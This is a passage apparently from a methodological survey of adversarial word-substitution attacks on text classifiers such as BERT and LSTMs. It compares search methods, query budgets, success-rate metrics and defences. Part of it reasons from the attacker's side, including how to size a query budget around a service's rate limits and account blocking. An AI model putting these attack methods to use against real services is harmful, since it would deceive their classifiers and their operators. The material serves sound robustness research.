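| Genetic attack | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| Swarm attack | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 98.4% |

Within each row, the new search's success rate is between 1.6 points lower and 4.8 points higher than the original's, but across search spaces it ranges from 71.1% to 98.4%. If Maheshwary and colleagues had run their method only in TextFooler's space and compared the result with the genetic attack's 66.3%, they could have reported a lead of 32.1 points, whereas the lead is 4.8 points when both methods search the same space.

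On these reviews, TextFooler beats the genetic attack by 32.5 points when each uses its own search space. The new search method gains 27.3 points just from moving between those two spaces. For this method at least, changing the space alone makes nearly as much difference as switching between the two complete attacks. On Yelp, the difference is 9.6 points between the attacks and 8.8 points between the spaces.

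This design compares the new search with each baseline, but it doesn't compare the baselines with each other, because no two of them share a row. The search spaces may also differ from those in the original papers. Maheshwary and colleagues list a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84 for the swarm attack, but Zang and colleagues describe no such constraint. The comparison within that row is still fair as long as both methods had to meet the minimum, but the 99.0% isn't a success rate for the swarm attack as published.

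*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* takes the same approach with five existing attacks, replacing only the search method in each with local search. At every step, local search can replace another word, restore an original word, or undo one replacement while making a different one. It makes whichever change helps most and stops when no change helps.

In the earlier example, greedy search got stuck after choosing a2 and b1. Local search can undo a choice, so it would replace a2 with a1, which changes the label.

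Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 settings. In TextFooler's space, with BERT and short film reviews, it raised the rate from 78.6% to 92.9%. That 14.4-point gain is much larger than the 3.9 points that Morris and colleagues measured for genetic search under TextFooler's constraints. (The paper's own summary puts the largest gains at about nine points, which its table contradicts.)

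The two experiments have different rules. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* counts an attack as a failure if it changes more than 25% of the words, and uses only texts of 10 to 100 words. The 25% limit probably hurts TextFooler's greedy search more, because greedy search never restores a word that turned out not to need changing. Local search never gained more than 1.9 points over particle swarm, which is already a strong search method.

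The paper also tested whether the attacker's score has the diminishing returns that would make greedy search close to optimal. The score met the strict definition on only one of 300 texts. This doesn't rule out the approximate version that Yoo and colleagues suggested, but it fits the finding that greedy search often misses successful attacks that a better method can find.

### Recent attacks

Some newer papers keep the search space fixed. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) compares ways of finding the most influential word in a text. Its alternatives to removing one word at a time remove larger pieces, such as whole sentences, and then search the most influential piece for the word. Every method then uses the same procedure to replace the word with a WordNet synonym, and attacks the same 1,000 texts from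 each dataset.

On long film reviews, every method succeeded on 98% or 99% of attempts against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on 70% or 71% against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. We would expect similar rates because every method can go on to change every word in the text, and the methods differ only in the order in which they reach the words. A better order mostly reduces the number of queries needed.

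The GPT-2 results are an exception. Belde and colleagues report success rates of 98% or 99% for two of their new methods used separately, but 69% for the two combined. The candidates were the same, so a looser search space can't explain the difference. Unless the 69% figure is a mistake, the order of the words would have to matter far more against GPT-2 than it did against DistilBERT.

It is harder to credit the search method when an attack's constraints change during the search. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, present a hard-label attack that looks for a small set of words holding the prediction in place, so that changing the other words rarely affects the label. It then replaces the words in that set. The attack also limits the share of words that may change, using

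limit = min(maximum, base + remaining queries / text length).

The paper describes this limit as adapting to the remaining budget, but on a short text it stays at its maximum for most of the search. With a 20-word text and 20 queries left, the last term is still 1, or 100% of the words. The attack starts with 100 queries, so the limit can't drop below its maximum until at least 80 have been used.

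Liang and colleagues tested what happens when the limit is fixed at 10% of the words. These are the success rates against an LSTM:

| Version | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Limit fixed at 10% | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Random words in place of the chosen set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Best competing attack | 14.5% | 48.3% |

The full attack's success rate is 2.3 points higher than its best competitor's on both datasets, but with the fixed limit it falls slightly behind on both. The way it chooses words clearly helps, since choosing them at random lowers the success rate by 3.1 points on Yelp and 4.6 on the film reviews. But the flexible limit adds 2.4 and 3.4 points, which is more than the whole lead. The lead could be credited to the search method only if the competing attacks had been given an equally generous limit.

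*OASIS* (2026) reports that sequences of hard-label attacks consistently outperform strong single attacks, but the gain may come from a larger search space rather than better search. If the attacks in a sequence take their candidates from different sources, the sequence can produce texts that none of them could produce alone. A higher success rate for the sequence could count as evidence of better search only if the single attack had access to all the same candidates and combinations.

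## Setting a query budget and reading success against queries

Most of the success rates compared in the last section come from attacks with no limit on queries. A real service may cap, charge for or block heavy use, so the rate also depends on the query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may make on one input. For a budget of q queries,

S(q) = inputs broken within q queries / inputs attacked.

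If an attack breaks one review on its 35th query and another on its 410th, the first counts as a success at any budget of 35 or more, and the second only at 410 or more. The success rate S(q) therefore never falls as the budget q grows. Researchers can usually get the whole curve from one long run by recording the query at which each input broke. But an attack whose behaviour depends on its budget needs a separate run for every budget. PivotAttack, for example, allows more changed words while many queries remain.

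### What each search method costs

Yoo and colleagues give the number of queries each search method uses in terms of the text length W and the number of candidates per word T. The last column gives this number for a 20-word text with 10 candidates per word, assuming a beam width b of 8, a population p of 60, g = 20 rounds, and an attack that never succeeds early.

| Search method | Cost grows with | Most queries, W = 20, T = 10 |
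|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | W × T | 220 |
| Plain greedy | W² × T | 2,100 |
| Beam search | b × W² × T | 15,400 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | about 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | about 240,000 |

Greedy search with ranking uses 20 queries for the ranking and 200 to try each replacement once, for a total of 220. Plain greedy search tries all 200 replacements before its first change, 190 before its second, and so on down to 10, for a total of 2,100 queries. On a 40-word text, the ranking method would need 440 queries, twice as many, and plain greedy search would need 8,200, about four times as many.

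The measured query counts are lower because successful attacks stop early, but they grow with text length in a similar way. Yelp reviews average about 152 words and short film reviews about 20. Against BERT in the embedding space, ranking by deletion took an average of 29 queries on the film reviews and 189 on Yelp, while plain greedy search took 35 on the film reviews and 810 on Yelp. The number of queries the genetic algorithm makes doesn't depend directly on text length, so it used about three times as many as beam search with a width of 8 on the film reviews but slightly fewer on Yelp.

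Ranking words doesn't always save queries. On SNLI in the embedding space, plain greedy search averaged 7 queries, while ranking by deletion averaged 22. If a text has fewer acceptable replacements than words, trying every replacement takes fewer queries than ranking the words.

### How a larger candidate set can lower the rate

Suppose an attack with word ranking has a budget of 120 queries for a 20-word text. The ranking uses 20 queries, which leaves 100. The attack can then try every candidate for 10 words if each word has 10 candidates, but for only 2 words if each has 50.

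If the label flips only after changes to the three highest-ranked words, the attack with 10 candidates per word succeeds in 50 queries. The attack with 50 candidates would need 170, so it runs out of queries first. On another text, the only replacement that works might be the 30th candidate for the top word. The attack with 50 candidates finds it within 70 queries, but the smaller set doesn't include it. Which set gives the higher success rate depends on how common each kind of text is and on the budget. The smaller set may lead at 120 queries and the larger one at 1,020, which is enough to try all 50 candidates for every word.

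This is consistent with the earlier proof that a larger search space can't lower the success rate, because that proof is for an exhaustive search with no limit on queries.

The number of candidates affects PWWS even earlier, because PWWS tries every replacement for every word when it ranks the words. On the same text with 10 candidates per word, the ranking alone takes 220 queries, so a budget of 120 would run out before the attack had changed anything. In the Yelp results of Yoo and colleagues, switching from the embedding to HowNet raised the average number of queries from 259 to 1,300 for PWWS, but only from 187 to 344 for ranking by masking.

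An attack can search a large candidate set with fewer queries by skipping replacements that rarely work. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) records how much each replacement lowered the model's confidence on earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, the attack tries only the replacements that a statistical test ranks above a benchmark replacement. The paper reports 32.6% fewer queries on average with competitive success when queries are unlimited, and several times the success of competing attacks under a query budget.

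### What the measured curves look like

Yoo and colleagues plotted attack success against query budgets of up to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on film reviews and SNLI. On Yelp and the film reviews, the word-ranking methods led at small budgets, but plain greedy search and beam search overtook them at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind both groups. At the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order beat ranking them by masking or deletion, because it could start replacing words immediately. The order of methods differed on SNLI, where ranking took queries that other methods could use for replacements.

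On average, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search with a width of 8, for a success rate 1.2 points higher. The 6.3 leaves out one setting where the ratio was about 70, and including it raises the average to 10.8. The median ratio over the 15 settings, about 3.7, describes a typical case better than either average. Almost all of the gain in success rate comes from Yelp, where particle swarm led by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the shorter texts.

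A search method can succeed far more often than others under a query budget, even if it does slightly worse with unlimited queries. Maheshwary and colleagues varied the budget from 0 to 2,500 queries on 500 texts, with every method searching the same WordNet space. At 1,000 queries, their method fooled both target models on at least 200 more long film reviews than the best baseline, a gap of at least 40 percentage points if each attack ran on all 500 texts. With no query limit, its success rate against BERT on these reviews was 1.1 points below that of PWWS.

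The average query counts help explain the difference. In successful attacks on BERT, the new method averaged 563 queries per review and PWWS averaged 1,584, so a budget of 1,000 lies between them. PWWS would have caught up at larger budgets. Researchers who chose a budget after seeing the curves could maximize the apparent lead or make it disappear.

The paper reports the 200 extra reviews as a gain of "44.4%". That figure fits 200 divided by a new total of 450, which would make the baseline 250. It can't be relative to the baseline, because the baseline would then be 450 and the new total 650, which is more than the 500 texts.

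Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *TextHacker* that population methods did badly at small query budgets. Their own attack uses only the target model's labels, while the genetic and particle swarm attacks they compared it with also use its probabilities. Against BERT on long film reviews, with a budget of 2,000 queries, the success rate was 81.5% for TextHacker, 60.3% for particle swarm and 50.9% for the genetic attack. The swarm and genetic attacks improved quickly at larger budgets but stayed below TextHacker.

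However, the result depends heavily on the population size. An appendix gives the rates for two sizes at the same budget of 2,000, with the share of words changed in brackets:

| Attack | Population of 4 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 88.2% (9.4%) | 35.5% (3.4%) |
| Particle swarm | 75.6% (6.4%) | 47.3% (2.8%) |
| TextHacker | 81.5% (3.4%) | 80.6% (4.7%) |

With a population of 4, the genetic attack has a higher success rate than TextHacker, although it changes almost three times as many words. The experiment allowed four synonyms per word, so by the formula above, one round for 30 members takes about 120 queries. A budget of 2,000 queries allows 16 rounds with 30 members and 125 with 4. The population of 30 therefore runs out of queries before it has changed enough words in a long review. To compare attacks fairly at a fixed budget, researchers should tune each one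 for that budget on inputs outside the test set.

### Recent attacks that use few queries

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, report a success rate of 99.7% with an average of 27.5 queries per success. They attacked BERT on 1,000 long film reviews and compared their method with eight others. E2A, a 2021 attack that learns which words matter from separate training data, came closest in queries, with a success rate of 99.4% and an average of 39.3 queries. Their own attack has no query budget and stops when the label changes or after 30 substitutions.

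The attack needs few queries per review because most of the work happens in a preparation phase. In that phase, it collects substitutions that have flipped labels before and scores each by how much it lowers the model's confidence, how often it works, and how much it changes the meaning. To attack a review, it applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes, then removes any that weren't needed.

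The average leaves out the queries used in preparation. According to the paper, a full dictionary holds about 250,000 scored pairs of a word and a replacement. If scoring a pair takes one query to the target, building the dictionary adds 250 queries per review when spread over the 1,000 evaluated reviews. The best result also follows 2,000 practice attacks, which at about 27.5 queries each would add another 55 per review. These additions are negligible for an attacker who plans to alter a million reviews, but not for one who plans to alter ten. TextFooler averaged 107 queries in the same experiment, so even without the practice attacks, the dictionary would save queries overall only after more than 3,000 reviews.

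Enhos and colleagues also built the dictionary on a different model and then used it against the target. Without any practice attacks on the target, this version succeeded on 97.7% of reviews with an average of 31.2 queries. This result is more relevant to an attacker who has never queried the target. The success rate may be high partly because the target was a BERT model fine-tuned on only 1,000 reviews.

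The attack in *LBA*, from July 2026, assumes hard-label access and works within fixed budgets. It starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then repeatedly proposes a change to one of the altered words. Before spending a query on a proposal, it estimates from earlier results and text-quality scores whether the proposal is promising. The budgets depend on TextFooler's average query count for each dataset, which was 110 for short film reviews and 733 for long ones:

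| Dataset | Smallest budget | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| News topics | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Yelp | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

On short film reviews, the new attack's success rate against BERT was 90.7% with 50 queries and 94.6% with 150. Its four hard-label competitors had exactly the same rates, because all five attacks use the same method to find their first altered text. Once an attack has a text that fools the model, it uses the remaining queries to improve that text, so the new attack's advance is in the quality of its texts. With 50 queries, it changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the best hard-label competitor. With 150, the gap was smaller, at 12.1% compared with 14.4%.

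The two soft-label baselines show why testing at one query budget isn't enough. With budgets of 50, 100 and 150 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 13.7%, 51.9% and 73.2% of the short film reviews, and TextBugger, another word-ranking attack, succeeded on 32.6%, 58.9% and 63.3%. TextBugger is ahead at 50 and 100 queries but about ten points behind at 150.

### Why average query counts mislead

Many papers, including those of Yoo and colleagues, Maheshwary and colleagues and Enhos and colleagues, average the number of queries over successful attacks only. An attack can then look efficient by failing on every input that would have taken many queries. This invented case shows two attacks on the same 100 inputs:

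| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs broken at 40 queries | 50 | 50 |
| Inputs broken at 200 queries | 0 | 30 |
| Inputs not broken after 400 queries | 50 | 20 |
| Average over successes | 40 | 100 |
| Average over all inputs | 220 | 160 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 440 | 200 |

B does at least as well as A at every budget, and much better from 200 queries on. B's average query count over successes is still two and a half times as high, because it includes the 30 harder inputs that A never broke. The other two averages include the queries spent on failures and correctly show B as the better attack. The last row would matter most to an attacker who pays for each query.

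Cutting the runs short changes the averages too. With a budget of 100 queries, B's 30 slower successes become failures, and its average over successes drops from 100 to 40. B now looks much more efficient, although the attack hasn't changed. The average over all inputs becomes 70 for both attacks, so it doesn't show B's advantage at larger budgets.

If an attack stops when it succeeds and otherwise uses its whole budget B, the success curve also gives the average spending per input:

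average queries = [1 − S(0)] + [1 − S(1)] + … + [1 − S(B − 1)].

Each term is the share of inputs that the attack has not yet broken and is therefore still querying. For attack A with a budget of 400, this gives 40 × 1 + 360 × 0.5 = 220, as in the table. Many different curves have the same total, so the average doesn't determine the curve.

A simpler summary is the number of queries by which the attack has succeeded on half of its inputs. This treats each failure as needing more queries than the budget allows, without estimating how many more. It is defined only if the success rate reaches 50% within the budget.

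The average number of queries reported for the same attack also varies widely between papers. For TextFooler against BERT on long film reviews, Maheshwary and colleagues report 1,130 queries, *LBA* 733 and Enhos and colleagues 107. The reviews average about 215 words, so 107 queries would be too few to test deleting each word of a typical review once. The experiments must have differed in the texts, the implementation or the way queries were counted, so an average copied from one paper into another would be meaningless.

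Other averages taken only over successful attacks have the same weakness. With a budget of 50 queries, TextFooler's text-quality averages cover only the easiest 13.7% of the film reviews. *LBA* therefore excludes from its quality comparison any attack whose success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others. Comparing quality only on the inputs that every attack broke would be fairer still.

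### Which queries to count

Every text sent to the target model should count as a query, whatever the attack uses the output for. This includes the queries in the ranking stage and the query on the original text, which the attack needs to measure any drop in probability. In the example with a budget of 120, counting the query on the original text leaves 99 for replacements. That is enough to try every candidate for only 9 words if each word has 10 candidates, or for only 1 word if each has 50.

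For a hard-label attack, the query count includes the search for a first text that fools the model and the checks made while restoring original words. *LBA* and Yu and colleagues both count this initial search toward the query budget. An attack that left it out could appear to need almost no queries, because finding the first text often determines whether the attack succeeds.

A query budget should state how it counts repeated texts. Beam search can reach the same text by changing "perfect" and then "actor", or the other way round, and a genetic algorithm can produce the same child twice. If the attack software stores earlier answers, it doesn't have to send the text again, so the repeat adds no query. If it does send the text again, the service will bill and log both copies. The number of distinct texts can therefore differ from the number of texts sent in the same run. A budget should count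 texts sent, and an attack should benefit from stored answers in a comparison only if the competing attacks can store them too.

Queries made before the attack are harder to assign to individual inputs. The dictionary built by Enhos and colleagues is reused for every later input, so the clearest approach is to report the total queries used to build it separately from the queries per input. Queries are also hard to assign in attacks like BufferSearch that learn from earlier inputs. The 500th text may take far fewer queries than the first, so the average depends on how many texts the attack has seen and in what order.

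Calls to the attacker's own models don't count as queries, but they take time. Yu and colleagues measured 5.7 minutes per attack for TextHacker against Amazon's sentiment service. Two competing attacks that also run a sentence encoder on their candidates took 8.7 and 9.3 minutes.

### Why soft-label and hard-label results need separate tables

At 50 queries on short film reviews, *LBA* lists hard-label attacks at 90.7% success and TextFooler, which sees the probabilities, at 13.7%. Seeing less of the output can't explain this gap, because a soft-label attacker can always ignore the probabilities and run the hard-label attack. At any budget, the best possible soft-label attack is therefore at least as good as the best possible hard-label one.

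The gap comes from how the attacks search. TextFooler changes one word at a time, so at 50 queries it has usually tried replacements for only a few words. The hard-label attacks start with a heavily altered text. The hard-label genetic attack described at the start still had 31% of the words changed after 50 queries.

Success rates also depend on how many words an attack may change. Yu and colleagues count a success only if the attack changes less than 25% of the words. Under that rule, a hard-label genetic attack with 2,000 queries succeeded against BERT on 65.8% of short film reviews. *LBA* reports 90.7% for the same attack with 50 queries. Part of the gap may come from the candidate sets, because Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word.

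To measure how much class probabilities raise an attack's success rate, researchers need to run the same attack with and without them. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) includes both versions of MAYA, an attack that rewrites whole sentences, among its baselines. MAYA succeeded against BERT on 75.2% of news texts with probabilities and 71.3% without. On long film reviews the rates were 54.7% and 49.8%, and on Yelp 52.8% and 48.9%. This gain of four or five points probably underestimates how much probabilities can help, because MAYA uses them only to choose among finished rewrites. Moraffah and Liu's own attack uses them to guide each new rewrite, and reaches 81.2% on the news texts.

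Separate tables for the two kinds of access keep these questions apart. Within each table, the attacks should have the same budget, the same candidate sets and the same limit on changed words. An attack like the one by Enhos and colleagues doesn't fit neatly in either table, because its preparation needs probabilities but the attack, as they describe it, then checks only the label. It belongs with the hard-label attacks only if the preparation ran on a different model.

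### Choosing a budget

The query budget for an attack on a deployed service should come from whichever limit the attacker reaches first. Suppose a service accepts 500 texts per account per day, and an attacker with four accounts wants to alter 10 reviews in a day. The rate limit allows 4 × 500 / 10 = 200 queries per review. If each query costs a fifth of a cent and the attacker will spend at most 30 cents per review, they can afford 150. If the service also blocks an account after 30 nearly identical texts, the four accounts can send about 120 versions of the first review, but they would then be blocked before the attacker could start on the second. The realistic budget is about 120 queries in total, or 12 per review.

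Price also limits what researchers can measure. Yu and colleagues attacked only 20 reviews on Amazon's service because of the cost. At 2,000 queries per review, each attack method could still need 40,000 calls. TextHacker succeeded on 15 of the 20 reviews and its two competitors on 13 each. The 95% interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 53% to 89%, so the test shows that TextHacker can work on a commercial service but not which method is best.

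A developer testing their own model has no rate limit and should usually allow many more queries than an attacker is expected to have. A low success rate at a small budget may reflect an inefficient attack rather than a robust model. For example, with 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% of reviews, while the hard-label attacks found a misclassified version of 90.7% of the same reviews, though people might not accept all of those versions as valid.

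## Comparing target models that differ in clean accuracy

When researchers run the same attack on several target models, the success rate and the after-attack accuracy can rank the models in opposite orders. Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 30% and model B's from 70% to 25%. Model A is more robust by after-attack accuracy, but model B is more robust by success rate, because the attack succeeds on 68% of the examples A originally classified correctly (65/95) and 64% of those B did (45/70).

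| | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-attack accuracy | 30% | 25% | A |
| Drop in accuracy | 65 points | 45 points | B |
| Success rate | 65/95 = 68.4% | 45/70 = 64.3% | B |

B has the lower success rate, yet A still labels more texts correctly.

The success rate measures how often an attack can change a model's correct predictions. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes those predictions harder to overturn. After-attack accuracy measures the share of all texts that the model would still classify correctly if every text were attacked. It is usually more useful for choosing a model to deploy, because it counts the errors the model makes without an attack as well as those an attacker causes.

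Most services receive a mixture of ordinary and altered texts. If attackers alter a share q of them, chosen at random, then

accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × after-attack accuracy.

With q = 0.2, A is right on 82% of texts and B on 61%. A is more accurate at every value of q because it is more accurate both before and after the attack.

Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy can rank two models differently only if the models' clean accuracies are far enough apart. After-attack accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attempts that fail, which is 31.6% for A and 35.7% for B. B's share is 1.13 times A's, but A's clean accuracy is 1.36 times B's, so A has the higher after-attack accuracy even though attacks on it succeed more often. If the clean accuracies were equal, both measures would give the same order.

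### Reversals in published results

TextFooler's results on fake-news articles show a reversal of this kind. Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers, each on 1,000 articles:

| Model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Drop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 96.7% | 15.9% | 80.8 points | 83.6% |
| LSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 77.6 points | 82.6% |
| BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 78.5 points | 80.3% |

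BERT looks least vulnerable by success rate and after-attack accuracy. The LSTM looks least vulnerable by the drop in accuracy, but its drop is smallest only because it started with lower accuracy.

The differences are small. The LSTM's accuracy drops by 0.9 points less than BERT's, which is nine articles. The attack's success rate is 2.3 points lower against BERT than against the LSTM, a difference with a p-value of about 0.2 if we treat the two results as separate samples. The LSTM's smaller drop also depends on its clean accuracy of 94.0%, which, as noted earlier, is doubtful. If we used the 99.9% that the paper lists elsewhere for all three models, the drops would be 84.0 points for the convolutional network, 83.5 for the LSTM and 80.6 for BERT, and BERT would look least vulnerable on every measure.

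The success rate and after-attack accuracy can give opposite results, as they do in a few of the comparisons in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained some classifiers to detect a bias using only 600 examples of it, and trained others on 12,000 examples of a different bias first. For a medium-sized GPT-2 model detecting gender bias, the extra training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%. The model looks worse by average success rate over two attacks, which rose from 45.2% to 49.1%, but very slightly better by after-attack accuracy, which rose from 40.8% to 41.0%.

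Turbal and colleagues warn that after-attack accuracy can improve in this way even though a model has become less robust. But this happened in only two of their 30 averaged comparisons, and the improvement was under half a point in both. In most of the others, clean accuracy changed too little to outweigh the change in success rate.

### Each model faces a different set of texts

The attack's higher success rate against the better-trained GPT-2 model doesn't necessarily mean that the extra training made the model less robust. Out of every 1,000 texts, the better-trained version labelled about 63 more correctly before the attack, but only about two more afterwards. If the attack succeeded on most of the newly correct texts, its success rate would rise without the model getting worse on any text.

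This is a selection effect. An attack attempts only the texts that a model labels correctly, so attacks on a more accurate model include some texts that would be skipped for a less accurate one. These texts are probably harder to classify than average, and the model may have labeled them correctly by such a small margin that a single replacement can change the label.

Suppose models A and B each see 1,000 texts, and A is right on all 700 texts that B gets right, plus another 250. These invented counts match the earlier totals:

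| Texts | Attack succeeds on A | Attack succeeds on B |
|---|---|---|
| 700 that both label correctly | 420 (60.0%) | 450 (64.3%) |
| 250 that only A labels correctly | 230 (92.0%) | Not attempted |
| All attempts | 650 of 950 (68.4%) | 450 of 700 (64.3%) |

On the texts they share, A is the more robust model. The attack's overall success rate against A is higher because of the other 250. However, the same totals are also consistent with A being much less robust on the shared texts. The attack could have succeeded against A on anywhere from 400 to 650 of them, or 57.1% to 92.9%. We need the outcomes for individual texts to tell which model is more robust on them.

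Researchers who have saved those outcomes can compute each model's success rate on the texts that every model labelled correctly, without rerunning any attack. Each rate then covers the same texts, so McNemar's test works as it does for two attacks on one model.

The shared subset leaves out every text that only some of the models label correctly, so the 20 extra texts that A labels correctly both before and after the attack don't count in its favor. The subset also tends to contain easier texts, so success rates on it may be lower than on typical inputs. It shrinks as researchers add models. If three models have clean accuracies of 95%, 90% and 70%, between 55% and 70% of the texts are labeled correctly by all three, and one weak model can remove many texts from the comparison between two strong ones. A success rate on a shared subset is therefore meaningful only relative to the other models'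 rates on the same subset.

After-attack accuracy can be compared without selecting a subset, because it is measured on the same 1,000 texts for every model. A paired test can directly compare which texts each model still labels correctly, although the result combines robustness with clean accuracy.

The published totals don't show which fake-news classifier is most robust on the articles that all three classified correctly before the attack. The classifiers made 33, 60 and 22 mistakes, so there are between 885 and 940 such articles. If there are 940, the attack's success rate on them is 82.6% against the LSTM and could be anywhere from 79.5% to 83.5% against BERT.

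### How the search space changes the gap

The gap between two models also depends on how many texts the attack may choose from. The LSTM is easier to attack than BERT in all three of the search spaces that Yoo and colleagues tested, but by different amounts. These are the success rates of plain greedy search on Yelp reviews:

| Search space | LSTM | BERT | Gap in success rate | BERT's failure rate divided by the LSTM's |
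|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 53.0% | 39.5% | 13.5 points | 1.3 |
| WordNet | 80.0% | 63.2% | 16.8 points | 1.8 |
| HowNet | 98.2% | 93.2% | 5.0 points | 3.8 |

With HowNet, the attack success rate is close to 100% against both models, and this ceiling effect leaves little room for a gap. The attack fails on 6.8% of reviews against BERT and only 1.8% against the LSTM, so the five-point gap doesn't mean that the two models are nearly equally robust. The ratio of the failure rates is largest with HowNet, even though the gap in percentage points is smallest.

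A better search method can have the same effect. On short film reviews with HowNet, ranking by masking succeeded on 81.0% of attempts against the LSTM and 53.6% against BERT, a gap of 27.4 points. The gap was 9.0 points with plain greedy search and 6.6 with particle swarm. Ranking by masking therefore missed versions of many reviews that would have fooled BERT.

Comparing models by attack success rate is almost useless when the rates are close to 100%. TextFooler succeeded on 100% of long film reviews against a convolutional network and 99.7% against an LSTM, a difference of about three reviews. Researchers can make the comparison more informative by tightening the constraints or lowering the query budget for all the models until the rates fall well below 100%. If they go too far, nearly every attack fails and the models again look alike.

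Changing the attack can reverse the order of two models. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared eight defences and an undefended model. One defence, TAVAT, trains the model on word vectors shifted in directions that make it more likely to fail. On a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, TAVAT had the second-highest after-attack accuracy of the nine models under TextFooler, at 52.2%. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, it had the lowest, at 30.5%, compared with 32.2% for the undefended model. The last difference is small, but TAVAT's large gain under TextFooler clearly didn't carry over to misspellings.

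### Rerunning an attack or transferring its texts

Researchers can test a defended model by running the attack on it from the beginning, or by sending it texts that already fooled another model. In the second case, the attack is called a transferred attack. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) distinguishes "targeted" attacks, which aim at a specific model, from "static" ones made without any particular model in mind. (That use of "targeted" has nothing to do with requiring a particular wrong label.)

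Transferred texts can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a researcher attacks an undefended model, saves 500 successful texts, and finds that the defended model labels 300 of them correctly. The undefended model gets all 500 wrong because the researcher kept only texts that fooled it, so almost any other model would do better. If a second undefended model, trained with a different seed, labels 250 correctly, the defence accounts for only about 50 of the 300.

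Rerunning the attack avoids this, because each model faces texts made to exploit its own weaknesses. *SHIELD* (2020), a paper on a defence, made a new set of adversarial texts for every pair of attack and target model, for a total of 168 sets across 14 attacks, three datasets and four model architectures. The query budget also has to be the same for every model. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) set no limit on queries, since a smaller budget makes a defence look stronger. It also noted that the field had no established protocol for such tests.

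Even a rerun attack may fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. If a model outputs 100.00% confidence for every version of a text, a soft-label attack can't identify which replacement helped, even though a version that changes the label may exist. Wang and Lin discuss earlier work that calls this an "illusion of robustness". Transferred texts can reveal such failures. If one of them satisfies the attack's constraints and fools the model on an input where the rerun attack failed, the search missed a successful attack.

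*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, argues that every defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Against the model that always reports 100.00%, an adaptive attacker might ignore the probabilities and use a hard-label attack.

The same paper suggests running many attacks and keeping the best result for each input. Suppose a defended model labels 40% of texts correctly after one attack and 40% after another. Its after-attack accuracy against the pair is 40% if these are the same texts and zero if the two sets don't overlap. The average of the two rates is 40% in both cases.

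Transferred attacks can be strong. The one in *SEP-Attack* (2026) reached a success rate of 97.9% on long film reviews against a BERT model with the SHIELD defence. The paper reports a lead of 60.1% over the next-best attack, which would put that attack at about 38% if the lead is in percentage points, or 61% if it is relative. Either way, a researcher who tried only the other attacks would have greatly overestimated the defence. The defended model had a clean accuracy of 88.0%, so a success rate of 97.9% on the texts it classified correctly would leave an after-attack accuracy of about 2%.

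### Defences that lower clean accuracy

No attack can change the output of a classifier that labels every review positive. On a balanced dataset, its clean accuracy and after-attack accuracy are both 50%, and the attack success rate is 0%. It beats both A and B on after-attack accuracy and success rate, although nobody would want to use it. By the earlier formula, it would be right more often than A only if attackers altered more than 69% of the texts.

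Real defences can involve a milder version of the same trade-off. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes one that takes the vectors a model computes for the words of a text and removes the direction in which they vary most, to leave an attacker fewer weak directions to exploit. That direction also carries some information about the correct label, so the paper reports a slight loss of clean accuracy. When several directions were removed, clean accuracy fell sharply.

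The loss of clean accuracy can be much larger, and the choice of measure can make it easy to miss. *S-GBT* (2026) adds two training penalties, one that limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the input and one that limits how quickly that response can change. An earlier method, GBM, uses only the first. The paper measures "accuracy under attack" on 1,000 texts that the model had classified correctly, so the figure is 100% minus the success rate and can exceed clean accuracy. On long film reviews, a convolutional network with the new defence has 79.4% clean accuracy and 92.3% accuracy under the swarm attack.

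Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the after-attack accuracy on all texts. For the convolutional network on long film reviews, this reverses the ranking:

| Attack | New defence, as printed | GBM, as printed | New defence, all texts | GBM, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 80.3% | 76.3% | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| Genetic attack | 83.0% | 76.6% | 65.9% | 69.1% |
| Particle swarm | 92.3% | 84.3% | 73.3% | 76.0% |

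GBM comes out ahead because its clean accuracy is 90.2%, almost 11 points higher. This calculation assumes that GBM's printed figures also cover only correctly classified texts. If they cover all texts, GBM's lead is larger, and its attack success rate is also lower (15.4% under PWWS, compared with 19.7%).

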